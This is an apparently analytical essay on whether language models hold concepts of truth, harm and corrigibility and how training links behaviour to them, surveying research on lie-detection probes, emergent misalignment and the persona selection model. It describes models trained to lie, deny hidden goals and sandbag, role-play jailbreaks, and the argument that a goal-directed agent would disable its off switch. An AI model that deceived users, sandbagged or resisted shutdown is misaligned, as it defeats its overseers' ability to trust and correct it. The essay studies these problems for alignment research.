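If a model has one concept of truth, a probe trained on one type of statement should work on others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with true and false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts (such as the boiling point of water), logical inferences, facts within a fictional world (such as Frodo's journey to Mordor), and descriptions of ethical or unethical conduct. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one type worked well on the other four.

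The same probes, trained on the five types of truth, were almost useless for detecting flattery, scoring about 0.55. Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions to find out what it believed, then asked again with a short biography in which the user claimed expertise and stated an answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a sycophantic lie and paired it with a case where the model kept its original answer. A probe trained on every kind of data did well on all of it, including the flattery. Ying and colleagues conclude that the model has truth directions ranging from universal to very narrow.

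The joint probe could have succeeded even if the model has no single concept, because a classifier with 8,192 weights can add up several unrelated signals, such as one for false facts and another for flattery, that the model never combines. Ying and colleagues also found that pushing the model's activations along the general direction slightly lowered its confidence in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, whereas pushing along the narrow directions raised it. The model may therefore not use the general direction, even though researchers can detect it.

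Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with dozens of different instruction pairs and tested them on ten sets of deceptive and honest answers. The standard pair averaged a score of 0.689. The pair that did best overall on separate validation data averaged 0.721, and choosing the best pair for each kind of deception after seeing the test results raised the average to 0.797. The wording of the instructions explained about 71% of the variation in probe performance, while the topic of the training facts explained only 2.5%. On lies told under pressure about facts the model knew, the standard probe scored 0.374, well below chance, while one trained on instructions about dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697.

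Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found an even wider gap in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. A standard linear probe averaged 0.47 on four kinds of lie that were not in its training data, while probes trained separately on each kind averaged 0.93. The model's activations contained the information needed to detect each kind of lie, but a probe trained on one kind usually failed to detect another.

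The optimistic argument would be weaker if models represented different kinds of lie separately. If a model represents stating false facts differently from agreeing with a mistaken expert, training against false facts may connect its behaviour only to the first representation. Agreeing with a mistaken expert is also a case where honesty and approval-seeking lead to different answers.

### A probe with the developer's problem

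*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a model can hold a concept that a probe fails to detect. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and training rewards the model for reporting it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu fitted a probe for the true bit using only conversations with allies, then tested it on conversations with rivals. In a Gemma model that always lied to rivals, the probe scored 0.006, meaning it ranked almost every pair in the wrong order.

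With allies, the true answer and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so a probe fitted only on those conversations could learn to track either one. Its score on rival trials therefore doesn't show that the model had stopped representing the truth. When Jayabahu fitted a probe on both kinds of conversation, it scored a perfect 1.000 on the same rival trials. He notes that this probe also had about twice as much data, and that the prompt states the bit outright, so the probe may be reading a stored copy of the prompt rather than anything like a belief.

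If a developer has 10,000 rated answers, the honest ones are almost always the ones raters approved of, so the developer, like someone who has only talked to allies, can't easily tell honesty from approval. Jayabahu could resolve the ambiguity because he knew the secret bit in every conversation, including those with rivals.

### The same words from a liar and an honest model

To show that a model represents its own lying, and not just the kind of text liars produce, researchers need a lie and an honest answer with the same wording. For example, "I do not know the answer" is a lie only if the model knows the answer. Al Zami and colleagues used a set of hazardous questions on which models sometimes deny knowledge they had shown in earlier questioning. Nearly all the lies in this set are denials, so a detector that only checked for a denial would score 0.916 on Llama's answers without looking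 inside the model.

They then kept only replies consisting of exactly that sentence, which left 78 lies and 112 honest denials from Llama. Directions drawn from honest and deceptive role-play separated these no better than random directions, because they had mostly tracked how a reply was worded. Al Zami and colleagues had more success with a direction for whether the model knows the answer. They took 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could answer, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They added the same denials after both sets and used the average difference in activations between the sets as the direction. It separated lies from identically worded honest denials in two of four models, and narrowly in a third.

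Another approach is to train models to lie about themselves. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned models to hold a belief, for example that the user is a woman, and to deny holding it. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, such a model uses the feminine form "allée", but when asked directly, it says it has no information about the user's gender. The translation is evidence that the model holds the belief and hasn't just learned to repeat a denial. Cooney and colleagues found little evidence of real beliefs in most of the lying models that earlier researchers had built.

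Detectors worked fairly well when a prompt told models to lie, and across 31 models they improved with the model's general ability. On models trained to lie, one standard probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers, where guessing gives 50%) fell from 85% to 52%. A probe that read the model's activations at its reply to the question "did you lie?" fell less, from 81% to 65%.

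Four months later, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reported much better results on some of the same models. The researchers trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, chosen so that the transcript alone nearly always settles whether the final statement is false. They then tested the probes on cases where the transcript doesn't settle this. Of eight models trained to deny a hidden goal, AUROCs were between 0.904 and 0.997 on five and just over 0.8 on two more. The researchers also tested models developed in China that give false answers to politically sensitive questions, and all the probes reached at least 0.98 on all but the smallest. Nobody built those models to test lie detectors, so these results are some of the most natural evidence available.

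The score for the remaining model, which underperforms at mathematics on purpose, was 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the model may not believe it has this goal when someone merely asks about it, and the score rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour. They may be right, but anyone whose probe fails can say that the model didn't believe it was lying, and Cooney and colleagues point out that proving a hidden belief is itself a kind of lie detection.

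Some of the probes that did best here were small neural networks reading many layers at once, and a powerful enough classifier might learn the concept itself instead of finding it in the model. Simple linear probes also did well on the political answers, however, which counts against this explanation. So does a result from Hollinsworth and colleagues, who got about the same median score on the hidden-goal models, 0.913 against 0.908, by adding the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Similarly, *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) found that asking a censored model to classify its own answer was a strong way to detect its lies. A model that can often classify its own false statements as untruthful has a usable concept of at least this part of honesty.

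### Believing, misleading and sounding sincere

Probes can also show whether a model's representation of truth changes with what it says. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures, then probed how it represented falsehoods those figures would have believed, such as the view in Darwin's time that light travels through an invisible aether. On a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one, the fine-tuning moved these claims up by only 0.05, even though the model stayed in character on 98% of identity questions. Representations changed more in models that narrow fine-tuning had made broadly malicious. In the Llama version, falsehoods denying or praising historical atrocities moved up by 0.28. A model can therefore largely keep its representation of truth while saying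 something else, but further training can change that representation too. If it does, a model trained to say what it believes would still repeat the new error, because it would represent the error as true.

*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) suggests that truth probes measure something closer to a model's belief than to truth. When probes trained on ordinary true and false statements are applied to a model's own answers, they often disagree with the facts but help predict whether the model will retract an answer. This lends some support to the premise, since being honest requires a concept of what one believes.

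There is much less evidence on misleading statements. Hollinsworth and colleagues exclude answers that are true but misleading, and most other lie detectors also target false assertions. Luikham's *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) studies both omission and fabrication in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Some prompts told the model to deceive (instructed deception), and others only gave it a reason to (spontaneous deception). A probe trained on spontaneous deception recognised 93% of new fabrications and 77% of new omissions. One trained on instructed deception recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions, because it classified nearly everything as honest. The directions for the two settings still overlapped, with a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission (1 would mean identical directions, and chance here is about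 0.01). So the model seems to have some representation of leaving out what matters. However, this is one experiment on one model, and the person checking the automated labels for omission agreed with only 82% of them.

Models can recognise wording that sounds sincere. Al Zami and colleagues had difficulty because signals of wording are easier to detect than signals of knowledge, and a learner that prefers strong features would presumably have the same difficulty.

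### Whether the base model had the concept

POSSESSION concerns the base model, but most of these experiments used models that had already been through safety training, and that training might have created the representations the probes found. Ying and colleagues tested probes trained on factual, logical and similar truths in both base and chat versions of two Llama models. On sycophantic lies, the probes scored 0.74 in the base versions and 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. So the base models already had truth directions, and they represented sycophantic lies more like other falsehoods than the chat versions did.

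The higher figure for base models gives the optimistic view some support, although 0.74 is still a weak result. The fall after post-training is less encouraging, because post-training is supposed to use a concept of honesty, and here it seems to have moved one important kind of dishonesty further from the rest.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) review more general evidence in *The Persona Selection Model*. Tools that break a base model's activity into interpretable features usually still work after post-training, which suggests that most concepts carry over. They caution that concepts inherited from human text may be the easiest for people to interpret, in which case researchers will underestimate how much post-training has added. This caution also applies to probes.

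### Harm and refusal

A model that refuses to help with a crime may be acting on a concept of harm, or it may only have learned which requests to refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) tried to distinguish these possibilities by recording activations at the end of the user's request and at the end of the formatting text that follows it, just before the model answers. To separate harmfulness from refusal, it examined cases where the model mistakenly accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one. In these cases, activations at the end of the request grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the formatting text grouped by whether the model was about to refuse.

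The difference between a model's average activations for harmful and harmless requests gives a harm direction, and a refusal direction can be found in the same way. Adding either direction to the activations for a harmless request makes the model refuse it, so refusal alone can't show that the two directions represent different things. Researchers therefore appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. Adding the harm direction changed the model's answer for a harmless request from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", so the model would refuse a request that it still classified as harmless.

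*HARC* (2026) found the same separation in five families of models, though only in certain layers. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found that the harm reading also survived fine-tuning that attackers might use to make a model accept harmful requests. These results are good evidence that chat models have a concept of harm that goes beyond a list of things to refuse. The original study didn't include base models, so it can't show that the concept predates safety training.

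Models may also lack a single, unified concept of harm. Harm directions varied more across categories of risk than refusal directions did. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found that a model's harm reading for requests with the same aim depends partly on how openly they state it. The model may therefore represent a mixture of "would cause harm" and "sounds harmful", when developers want only the first.

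### When people disagree about what is harmful

Experiments on harm need labels, so researchers use cases that most people agree on. Ying and colleagues likewise took their ethical statements from a collection of conduct generally recognised as right or wrong. But disagreement about harm also arises in ordinary cases. If someone asks how to check an illegal drug for contaminants before taking it, a nurse might call the answer harm prevention, and a police officer might call it assistance with a crime. People also disagree about whether a joke about a prophet harms anyone, and whether a recipe for veal harms the calf.

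A model that predicts text by nurses, police officers and vegans needs to represent what each of them would call harmful, and probably does. It may also represent a rough average of their views. More data or a better probe won't produce agreement on what counts as harmful. Wentworth's reservation that values vary across cultures applies here.

In such cases the intended concept is the developer's policy, which might be to give safety information to adults but not to help them buy drugs. The base model already has concepts for the parts of this policy, but not for the whole. Safety training has to specify which parts to combine and what the exceptions are, and each choice adds to the description length. Raters who follow their own consciences instead of the policy will label the hard cases inconsistently, or will consistently apply a concept of harm that differs from the developer's.

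### Whether human text contains the intended kind of deference

Developers who want a deferential model want it to accept correction and shutdown from the people responsible for it. It shouldn't resist them, deceive them or quietly work around their decisions, but it also shouldn't obey just anyone who gives an order. The technical term for most of this is corrigibility.

Human writing often describes obedience, but rarely the kind of deference that safety training is meant to teach. Employees defer to keep their wages, soldiers to avoid punishment, and children because they have little choice, and all of them have limits to what they will accept. A clerk who accepts a poor review will usually fight dismissal, and readers admire the officer who refuses an unlawful order. A model that applied this ordinary concept of deference to itself might accept small corrections but resist large ones,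 which matter most for safety.

Marks and colleagues hold that post-training mainly selects among characters a model has learned to simulate. They list comfort with being turned off or modified among the traits that don't appear often in fiction. The most familiar fictional machines, such as HAL 9000 and the Terminator, are poor role models. HAL, for example, kills most of its crew to avoid being disconnected.

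Still, human writing contains parts of the intended concept of deference. Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore his orders while the Sirens sing. Other texts describe a patient who agrees to an operation that will change her personality, or a civil servant who carries out a policy she argued against and then hands her files to a successor. Byrnes's point about language also applies here. People have written about corrigibility for more than a decade, so a recent base model has probably learned the term from those discussions. It will also have learned the arguments that a capable AI would resist being corrected.

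### Whether corrigibility is a natural concept

Soares and his co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky think corrigibility conflicts with goal-directed reasoning. Suppose an agent expects to achieve 10 units of its goal if it keeps running and none if someone switches it off. There is a 20% chance that someone will, and disabling the switch would reduce what the agent achieves by 1 unit. It would achieve 8 units on average if it left the switch alone and 9 if it disabled it, so it disables it, and the same calculation applies to almost any goal.

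One possible fix is to give the agent 10 units whenever someone switches it off. It then has no reason to disable the switch, or to maintain it. If the switch breaks and mending it would lose the agent a hundredth of a unit, the agent leaves it broken. If it gets more than 10 units, it tries to get itself switched off. Soares, Yudkowsky and two co-authors examined such fixes in their 2015 paper *Corrigibility* and found none that met all their requirements. Yudkowsky thinks training could produce an agent that looks corrigible while it is weak, but that the reasoning against corrigibility would reappear once the agent was capable enough to work it out.

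Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind reinforcement learning from human feedback, took the opposite view in a 2017 essay also called *Corrigibility*. He imagined an agent that tries to do what its overseer would want now, instead of pursuing a fixed outcome. He argued that overseers want to stay informed and be able to correct mistakes, so an agent that understands them even roughly will help them do so. Designers then don't have to define the switch or decide how much the agent should value it. If the agent starts out slightly wrong, it helps the overseer find the error, so it tends to become more corrigible over time.

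Max Harms, a researcher at the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, developed a related proposal in *Corrigibility as Singular Target* (2024). He argues that earlier attempts failed because they added corrigibility to an agent that already had another goal, and the two goals competed. He proposes making corrigibility the agent's only goal. He also thinks that accepting shutdown, reporting honestly and avoiding manipulation all follow from the fairly simple idea of keeping the people in charge able to find and fix the agent's flaws.

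The calculation about the switch doesn't bear directly on POSSESSION. A model can have the concept of a perfectly corrigible agent even if no such agent would stay that way, just as it can have the concept of a perfectly selfless king. The calculation is a problem for later steps, in which training has to turn the concept into a lasting disposition. Harms's claim that corrigibility has a simple core matters more here. If he is right, a model trained on many texts about trust, delegation and error could represent corrigibility compactly, even though few characters display it. If corrigibility is only a list of behaviours that safety researchers want, each item will need its own examples.

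Researchers could test this the way Ying and colleagues tested truth. They could fit a probe to stories in which employees, patients and officials willingly accept correction, and check whether it responds to a machine that accepts being switched off. They would also need to include stories about people who comply out of fear or calculation, or the probe would have the same problem as Jayabahu's.

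### How the premise fares for each concept

The evidence that models hold the intended concepts is strongest for knowingly saying something false. Large models represent whether they are asserting something they would otherwise deny, and they can often report it when asked. The base models that researchers have checked have at least part of this concept before post-training. But "do not deceive the user" also covers flattery and misleading truths, where the evidence is weak or scarce. A model that seeks approval would deceive people in exactly these ways, because raters seldom notice them.

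The premise is plausible for clear cases of harm, though the best evidence comes from chat models rather than base models. It can't hold as stated for disputed cases, because the base model has several concepts of harm and the developer has to choose one.

The premise that models already hold the intended concepts is weakest for deference. A base model probably has the parts of the intended concept, but safety training may have to combine them, which would remove much of the head start that optimists expect from pretraining. Marks and colleagues recommend adding stories about AIs with the desired traits to the training data before post-training begins. Developers would have little reason to do this if ordinary human text already made the concept prominent.

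## From having a concept to acting on it

A model can represent a statement as false and still make it, as Cooney and colleagues' models did when they denied beliefs that their translations revealed. CHEAP USE is the premise that once a model has a concept, only a small change is needed to make its behaviour depend on that concept. For years people argued about this mostly in the abstract, but researchers now have a fairly specific account of how the change might happen, in which training selects a character that the base model can already play. They have looked inside several models for signs of this.

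### Knowing and caring

In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued in a forum post that GPT-4 should make Yudkowsky, Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) more hopeful about alignment. He distinguished between a system that merely understands what people value and one that will also give a usable verdict on any outcome described to it. He thought MIRI had expected such verdicts to be hard to get, apart from the problem of making a system act on them. Soares had written in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk he called the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom keeps filling a cauldron until the room floods a "pretty realistic" picture of AI. GPT-4 seemed unlikely to make that kind of mistake. It would tell anyone who asked which outcomes were good, about as reliably as an ordinary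 person, so Barnett concluded that specifying human values had turned out easier than MIRI's writers had said.

Yudkowsky replied that at no point since 1996 had he thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what a person would approve of. He thought the complexity of human values mattered because nobody has a dependable way to put anything into an AI's preferences, and a complicated target makes this harder and more dangerous than a single-bit target would. Soares repeated the point from his reply to Belrose and Pope that the hard part was making an AI care. Bensinger asked how, concretely, good language understanding would help people control a superintelligence.

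Barnett agreed that MIRI's writers had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values. He also agreed that GPT-4's verdicts don't show that it cares about those values, and that a good source of verdicts wouldn't solve the problem of motivation. MIRI's side granted that they had not expected AI to handle language so well so early. The two sides still disagreed about whether the verdicts mattered much. In support of Barnett, one could argue that human values now have a very short description, since a program only needs an instruction to ask GPT-4 what is good. One reply was that an instruction to phone a random person and ask them is just as short, and that nobody thinks it solves alignment.

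Another participant thought the phone call was a bad comparison. A person on the phone is slower than the AI and lacks the context of its decision, while a language model's understanding of values is in the same network that produces its actions. This argument comes closest to CHEAP USE. If the concept and the behaviour are in one network, a short connection between them might be enough, but it's still a question whether training makes that connection.

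They also disagreed about what "caring" means. Some asked what observation could show that a model only predicts human preferences and has none of its own. One commenter, who mostly shared MIRI's view of the history, said that current models do care about people's preferences, and that the real problem is getting powerful systems to care robustly, meaning with no competing aims, no slide into maximising approval, and no change under much stronger optimisation. Whether a model has "real" goals beyond its dispositions is a separate dispute. For CHEAP USE, we only need to ask whether the model's behaviour depends on the concept, which researchers can investigate by changing the model's internal activity and watching what it does.

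### Training as evidence about a character

The most developed account of the connection is the persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues set out in February 2026. It starts from what a network must learn to predict text. They gave the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. The model continued the story with David writing a lukewarm reference, which required it to represent that David wanted the job and that Linda didn't know this. Pretraining on a vast number of such passages teaches a model to simulate many characters, and so gives it a probability distribution over what an unfamiliar character might be like.

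In a chat, the model continues a script with two speakers, the user and the Assistant. Before safety training, the model has only a rough idea of who the Assistant is, and the character could be helpful, rude or manipulative. Each training example pairs an input *x* with an output *y*. It counts as evidence about what sort of character would say *y* in response to *x*, and training shifts weight towards characters who would. If *h* is a hypothesis about the Assistant, we can write this as Bayes' rule:

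*P*(*h* | *x*, *y*) ∝ *P*(*h*) · *P*(*y* | *x*, *h*)

A character's new weight is its old weight multiplied by the probability that the character would have given that answer, rescaled so that all the weights add up to one.

Suppose a user asks for code to handle uploaded files, and the training answer contains a serious security hole with no warning about it. The table uses invented figures for three characters and assumes that a second example of the same kind is independent of the first.

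| Character | Weight before training | Probability of giving such an answer | Weight after one example | Weight after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful helper | 90% | 0.1% | 8.7% | 0.03% |
| Careless programmer | 9% | 5% | 43.3% | 8.3% |
| Saboteur | 1% | 50% | 48.1% | 91.7% |

After two examples, the saboteur has nearly all the weight. A saboteur also lies and makes threats, so training on code could change how the model answers questions unrelated to code. Marks and colleagues use this to explain emergent misalignment, the finding that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it broadly malicious.

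The result depends on figures that nobody has measured. If careless programmers were as likely as saboteurs to leave such holes, the odds would stay at nine to one in favour of carelessness, and the same training would produce a careless model. A reader objected under the post that most insecure code comes from well-meaning people, so the account could have explained the opposite result just as easily. Marks replied that the training examples look deliberate, because the model fills in only a few lines of a template and those lines always contain a vulnerability. His answer is reasonable, but the reader was right that predictions made in advance would be stronger evidence than explanations afterwards.

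If the account is correct, CHEAP USE looks plausible. If training can shift weight to a character who is already honest, it doesn't need to build honest behaviour piece by piece. Marks and colleagues give three reasons to expect training to work this way. Characters in human text pursue many different goals in many different circumstances, so the machinery for simulating them is flexible. Safety training consists almost entirely of conversations in which a human-like character could plausibly have given the desired answers. They also think that deep learning tends to adapt existing structures, as evolution did when it produced wings, flippers and arms from the same forelimb bones.

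But a flatterer is a character too, and ordinary ratings can't make the model favour an honest Assistant over the flatterer, because both would give the same answers. The forum essay *are we aligning the model or just its mask* adds that raters are usually told to judge single answers, not characters. They may prefer the more agreeable answer each time, even if they would rather have an assistant who tells hard truths.

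The persona selection model also differs from the SELECTION premise, which says that training settles on the simplest disposition that fits. In the persona selection model, training may leave some weight on several characters, and the conversation then shifts that weight further. Marks and colleagues explain one kind of jailbreak this way. A prompt with many examples of the Assistant obeying harmful requests is overwhelming evidence that this Assistant obeys everything. A user who claims expertise and states a wrong answer might similarly bring out the flatterer in an otherwise honest model.

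### Signs of characters inside the network

If training works by choosing among characters, it should strengthen patterns that the base model already uses to represent them. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for this effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to break the model's activity into many features, or directions, only a few of which are active at once. They trained it on the base model's activity because they assumed that the features that matter for generalisation form during pretraining.

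They then fine-tuned GPT-4o to give bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They picked the 1,000 of the autoencoder's 2.1 million features whose activity on a set of test questions had risen most, averaged over nine misaligned models. They added each of these features to the original model's activity and kept the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers while leaving the answers mostly coherent. The strongest of the ten, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona" feature, responded in pretraining documents mainly to quotations from morally dubious characters, including a Nazi war criminal and a fictional villain. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The rise in its activity also separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one.

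When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the feature's activity already rose substantially, although the models still scored zero on the misalignment test. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also produced broad misalignment in a reasoning model. A reward carries little information, so Wang and colleagues suggest that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that only 120 examples of secure code brought a misaligned model's score back to zero. This suggests that a little training can greatly change a model's conduct, but the model was returning to a disposition it had had shortly before, and acquiring it for the first time may take much more training.

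*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open-weight models. Fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened those for safety and for being an assistant. Adding single features to aligned models produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

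Researchers can also start from a trait and look for its direction. A persona vector is roughly the difference between a model's average activity when it displays a trait and when it doesn't. Marks and colleagues describe work by Chen and others, who found such vectors for "evil", sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Adding a vector to the model's activity produced the trait. Prompts, examples in the conversation and fine-tuning all moved the model's activity along the same directions, as one would expect if training a model resembles giving it evidence in a prompt.

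These directions come from pretraining, at least in the models where researchers have checked. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) followed them through 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model, and found that they appeared early and stayed stable. This supports CHEAP USE, but it applies to sycophancy as much as to any trait a developer would want.

### The Assistant's place among the characters

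The villain features explain how training can go wrong. To find out whether the helpful Assistant also comes from pretraining, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped 275 roles, from editor and jester to ghost and hive, in three chat models. They wrote five instructions for each role and combined them with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers per role. They discarded answers that didn't express the role well enough, averaged the model's activity over each role's remaining answers, and looked for the directions along which the roles differed most. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation.

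The strongest direction was much the same in all three models. Roles like reviewer and consultant were at one end and roles like bard and ghost were at the other, with the models' default character close to the consultant end. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the default character's average activity minus the average activity over all the roles. Pushing a model towards the Assistant end made it less likely to produce harmful answers when a prompt told it to play a dangerous character. Pushing a model the other way made it more willing to say it had lived a human life or had another identity. For example, a model that normally said its name was Qwen introduced itself as a software developer called Alex Carter.

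Lu and colleagues then took the axis from two chat models and added it to the corresponding base models, which had not been trained to act as an assistant. They gave the base models unfinished sentences such as "My job is to" and collected 400 continuations at each steering strength. With stronger steering towards the Assistant end, the continuations more often described supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant, and less often a religious purpose. They also described the speaker as friendlier and kinder. Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant inherits mainly from helpful human characters that the base model already represented, and that it acquires other associations later, including that of being an AI.

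This is some of the best evidence that safety training has a helpful character to start from. But this kind of helpfulness is not the same as honesty, since an agreeable consultant may tell clients what they want to hear. The axis doesn't measure moral quality either. In Lu and colleagues' tests, an angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, though the demon led to more harmful answers. Similarly, adding the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it state more falsehoods, although adding a different feature, for sarcasm and satire, could. None of these experiments isolates a direction for "do not deceive the user" and shows that safety training strengthened it.

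Models can also fall out of character. The three chat models gave harmful answers to between 65% and 89% of prompts that assigned them a dangerous role, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the same questions came without a role. Models drifted away from the Assistant end of the axis during long conversations with emotionally vulnerable users or about the nature of AI, even though no one was trying to break their training. Lu and colleagues write that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to this region. When they stopped activity along the axis from falling below its usual level, harmful answers to the role-playing prompts fell by nearly 60%, with no loss of ability on the tests they used. Current training may therefore not be enough to keep a model in character, even though choosing the character seems to take only a small change.

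### The same answers under a different prompt

The persona selection model predicts that the same answer can teach a model different things depending on the prompt. Writing insecure code is evidence of malice if nobody asked for it, but only of obedience if the user did. Marks and colleagues compare a child praised for bullying with one praised for playing a bully in a school play. If the prompt requested insecure code, all three characters in the table above might provide it 80% of the time, so training on that answer would leave their weights at 90%, 9% and 1%.

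Developers can use this deliberately. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) begin each training example with an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, then remove the instruction when they test the model. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on school mathematics problems with correct answers rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used both Spanish and capitals when answering unrelated questions. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English but still often used capitals. An instruction about capitals had the reverse effect.

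They also tried three datasets that make models broadly misaligned. One contained nothing worse than odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The same instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", substantially reduced the misalignment from all three, but the models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data.

The instruction's meaning mattered. With the insecure code, a prompt saying that the model's code often contained a subtle error prevented most of the misalignment from spreading. A very similar prompt that said only that users often ask for code did not, and neither did a meaningless string of characters. Tan and colleagues also taught a small model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals, then fine-tuned it on answers in capitalised Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" limited the spread of Spanish about as well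 as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish, even though it doesn't mention a language. "You are Alice" worked less well against capitals. The Bob result is perhaps the study's most direct evidence that a character can carry a trait, but that evidence is weaker because the Alice prompt should have worked as well.

Tan and colleagues explain their findings without relying on characters. If the prompt already makes the trait likely, the training answer is less surprising, so there is less pressure to change the model in general. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) expresses this mathematically, with the change training still has to make equal to the total change needed minus what the prompt supplies. Suppose a model gives an answer one time in a thousand under a neutral prompt and half the time when the prompt requests it. To make the answer nearly certain, training has to add about 10 bits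 of log-probability in the first case but only 1 bit in the second, because the prompt has supplied the other 9. The same reasoning applies whether the trait is speaking Spanish or being malicious. So inoculation supports the general idea that training teaches whatever the prompt leaves unexplained, and the persona selection model is one version of that idea.

This suggests that a developer with 10,000 ratings, some from raters who were fooled, could write training prompts that ask for whatever answer the rater will like. Pleasing the rater would then count as following instructions rather than as a sign that the model is a flatterer. Tan and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, but they cite Azarbal and others, who found similar prompts effective against some kinds of gaming in reinforcement learning.

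But inoculation doesn't remove the trait. *Inoculation Prompting* reports that an instruction to write *secure* code could still bring out misaligned answers in models that had learned to write insecure code. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested models trained on data that normally leads them to identify as Hitler. One inoculation prompt largely prevented this when there was no special instruction, but the models still gave misaligned answers 6% of the time, compared with 11% without inoculation. Some harmless-looking instructions raised the rate significantly, including "Adopt a HHH LLM character" (HHH stands for helpful, honest and harmless). With a different inoculation prompt, no models identified as Hitler by default, but they did in 90% of answers when the prompt was used again.

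*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that, in Qwen2.5 models, prompts tended to bring a trait back when they put the network into an internal state similar to its state during training. Similarity of wording was a weaker predictor. The evidence is correlational and covers only two behaviours, but it fits the other results, in which inoculation changes what a model does by default and leaves the unwanted behaviour available in the right context. Changing the default is not enough for a developer who wants a disposition that holds across situations.

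### How much the characters explain

In *persona selection model*, a short summary of the longer post, Anthropic is confident that the account describes an important part of how today's assistants behave, but less confident that it is complete or will remain a good guide. Marks and colleagues describe possibilities ranging from a network that runs the Assistant like an operating system and has no aims of its own, to a network containing something that has its own goals and uses the Assistant as a mask.

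They also describe a middle case that matters for honesty. Suppose a base model can play one character whose knowledge ends in 2025 and another whose knowledge ends in 2020, and developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play the better-informed character as a liar, or to switch to the other character whenever the Olympics come up. If it switched, the character who answers would not be lying, because it has never heard of the event, but the system as a whole would still deceive the user. Checking only that character for honesty would miss the deception.

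One of their experiments suggests that safety training affects more than what the Assistant says. They wrote a message in the user's voice telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it would get a pleasant probability puzzle if a coin came up heads and a request for help with mass poisoning if it came up tails. Then they let the model continue the user's message. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of this test, the base model gave each outcome about even odds. The Assistant isn't speaking here, so its preferences have somehow affected the user's text. Under the operating-system view, this could be a trait leaking from one character to another. It might also mean that the network itself now has the preference.

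Marks and colleagues caution that inherited features may be the easiest to interpret. This applies especially to the toxic persona result, because Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on the base model's activity, so it was unlikely to find features that fine-tuning had created. Other researchers have looked for features specific to trained models, and in one study these made up less than 1% of the total. That is only mildly reassuring, because such features often concern refusal or responses to false information, both of which safety training is supposed to change.

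Other researchers reject characters as the explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that a fine-tuned model's answers became less misaligned as the test questions moved further from the fine-tuning data. Misalignment did not decline in this way when a prompt told a model to play an evil character. The paper concludes that fine-tuning does not replace the model's whole character with an evil one. That seems right, but Marks and colleagues' account doesn't require complete replacement, since they expect the mixture of characters to vary with context. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) keeps the idea of characters and tries to explain the variation by comparing the persona that the training prompt brings out with the model's default one.

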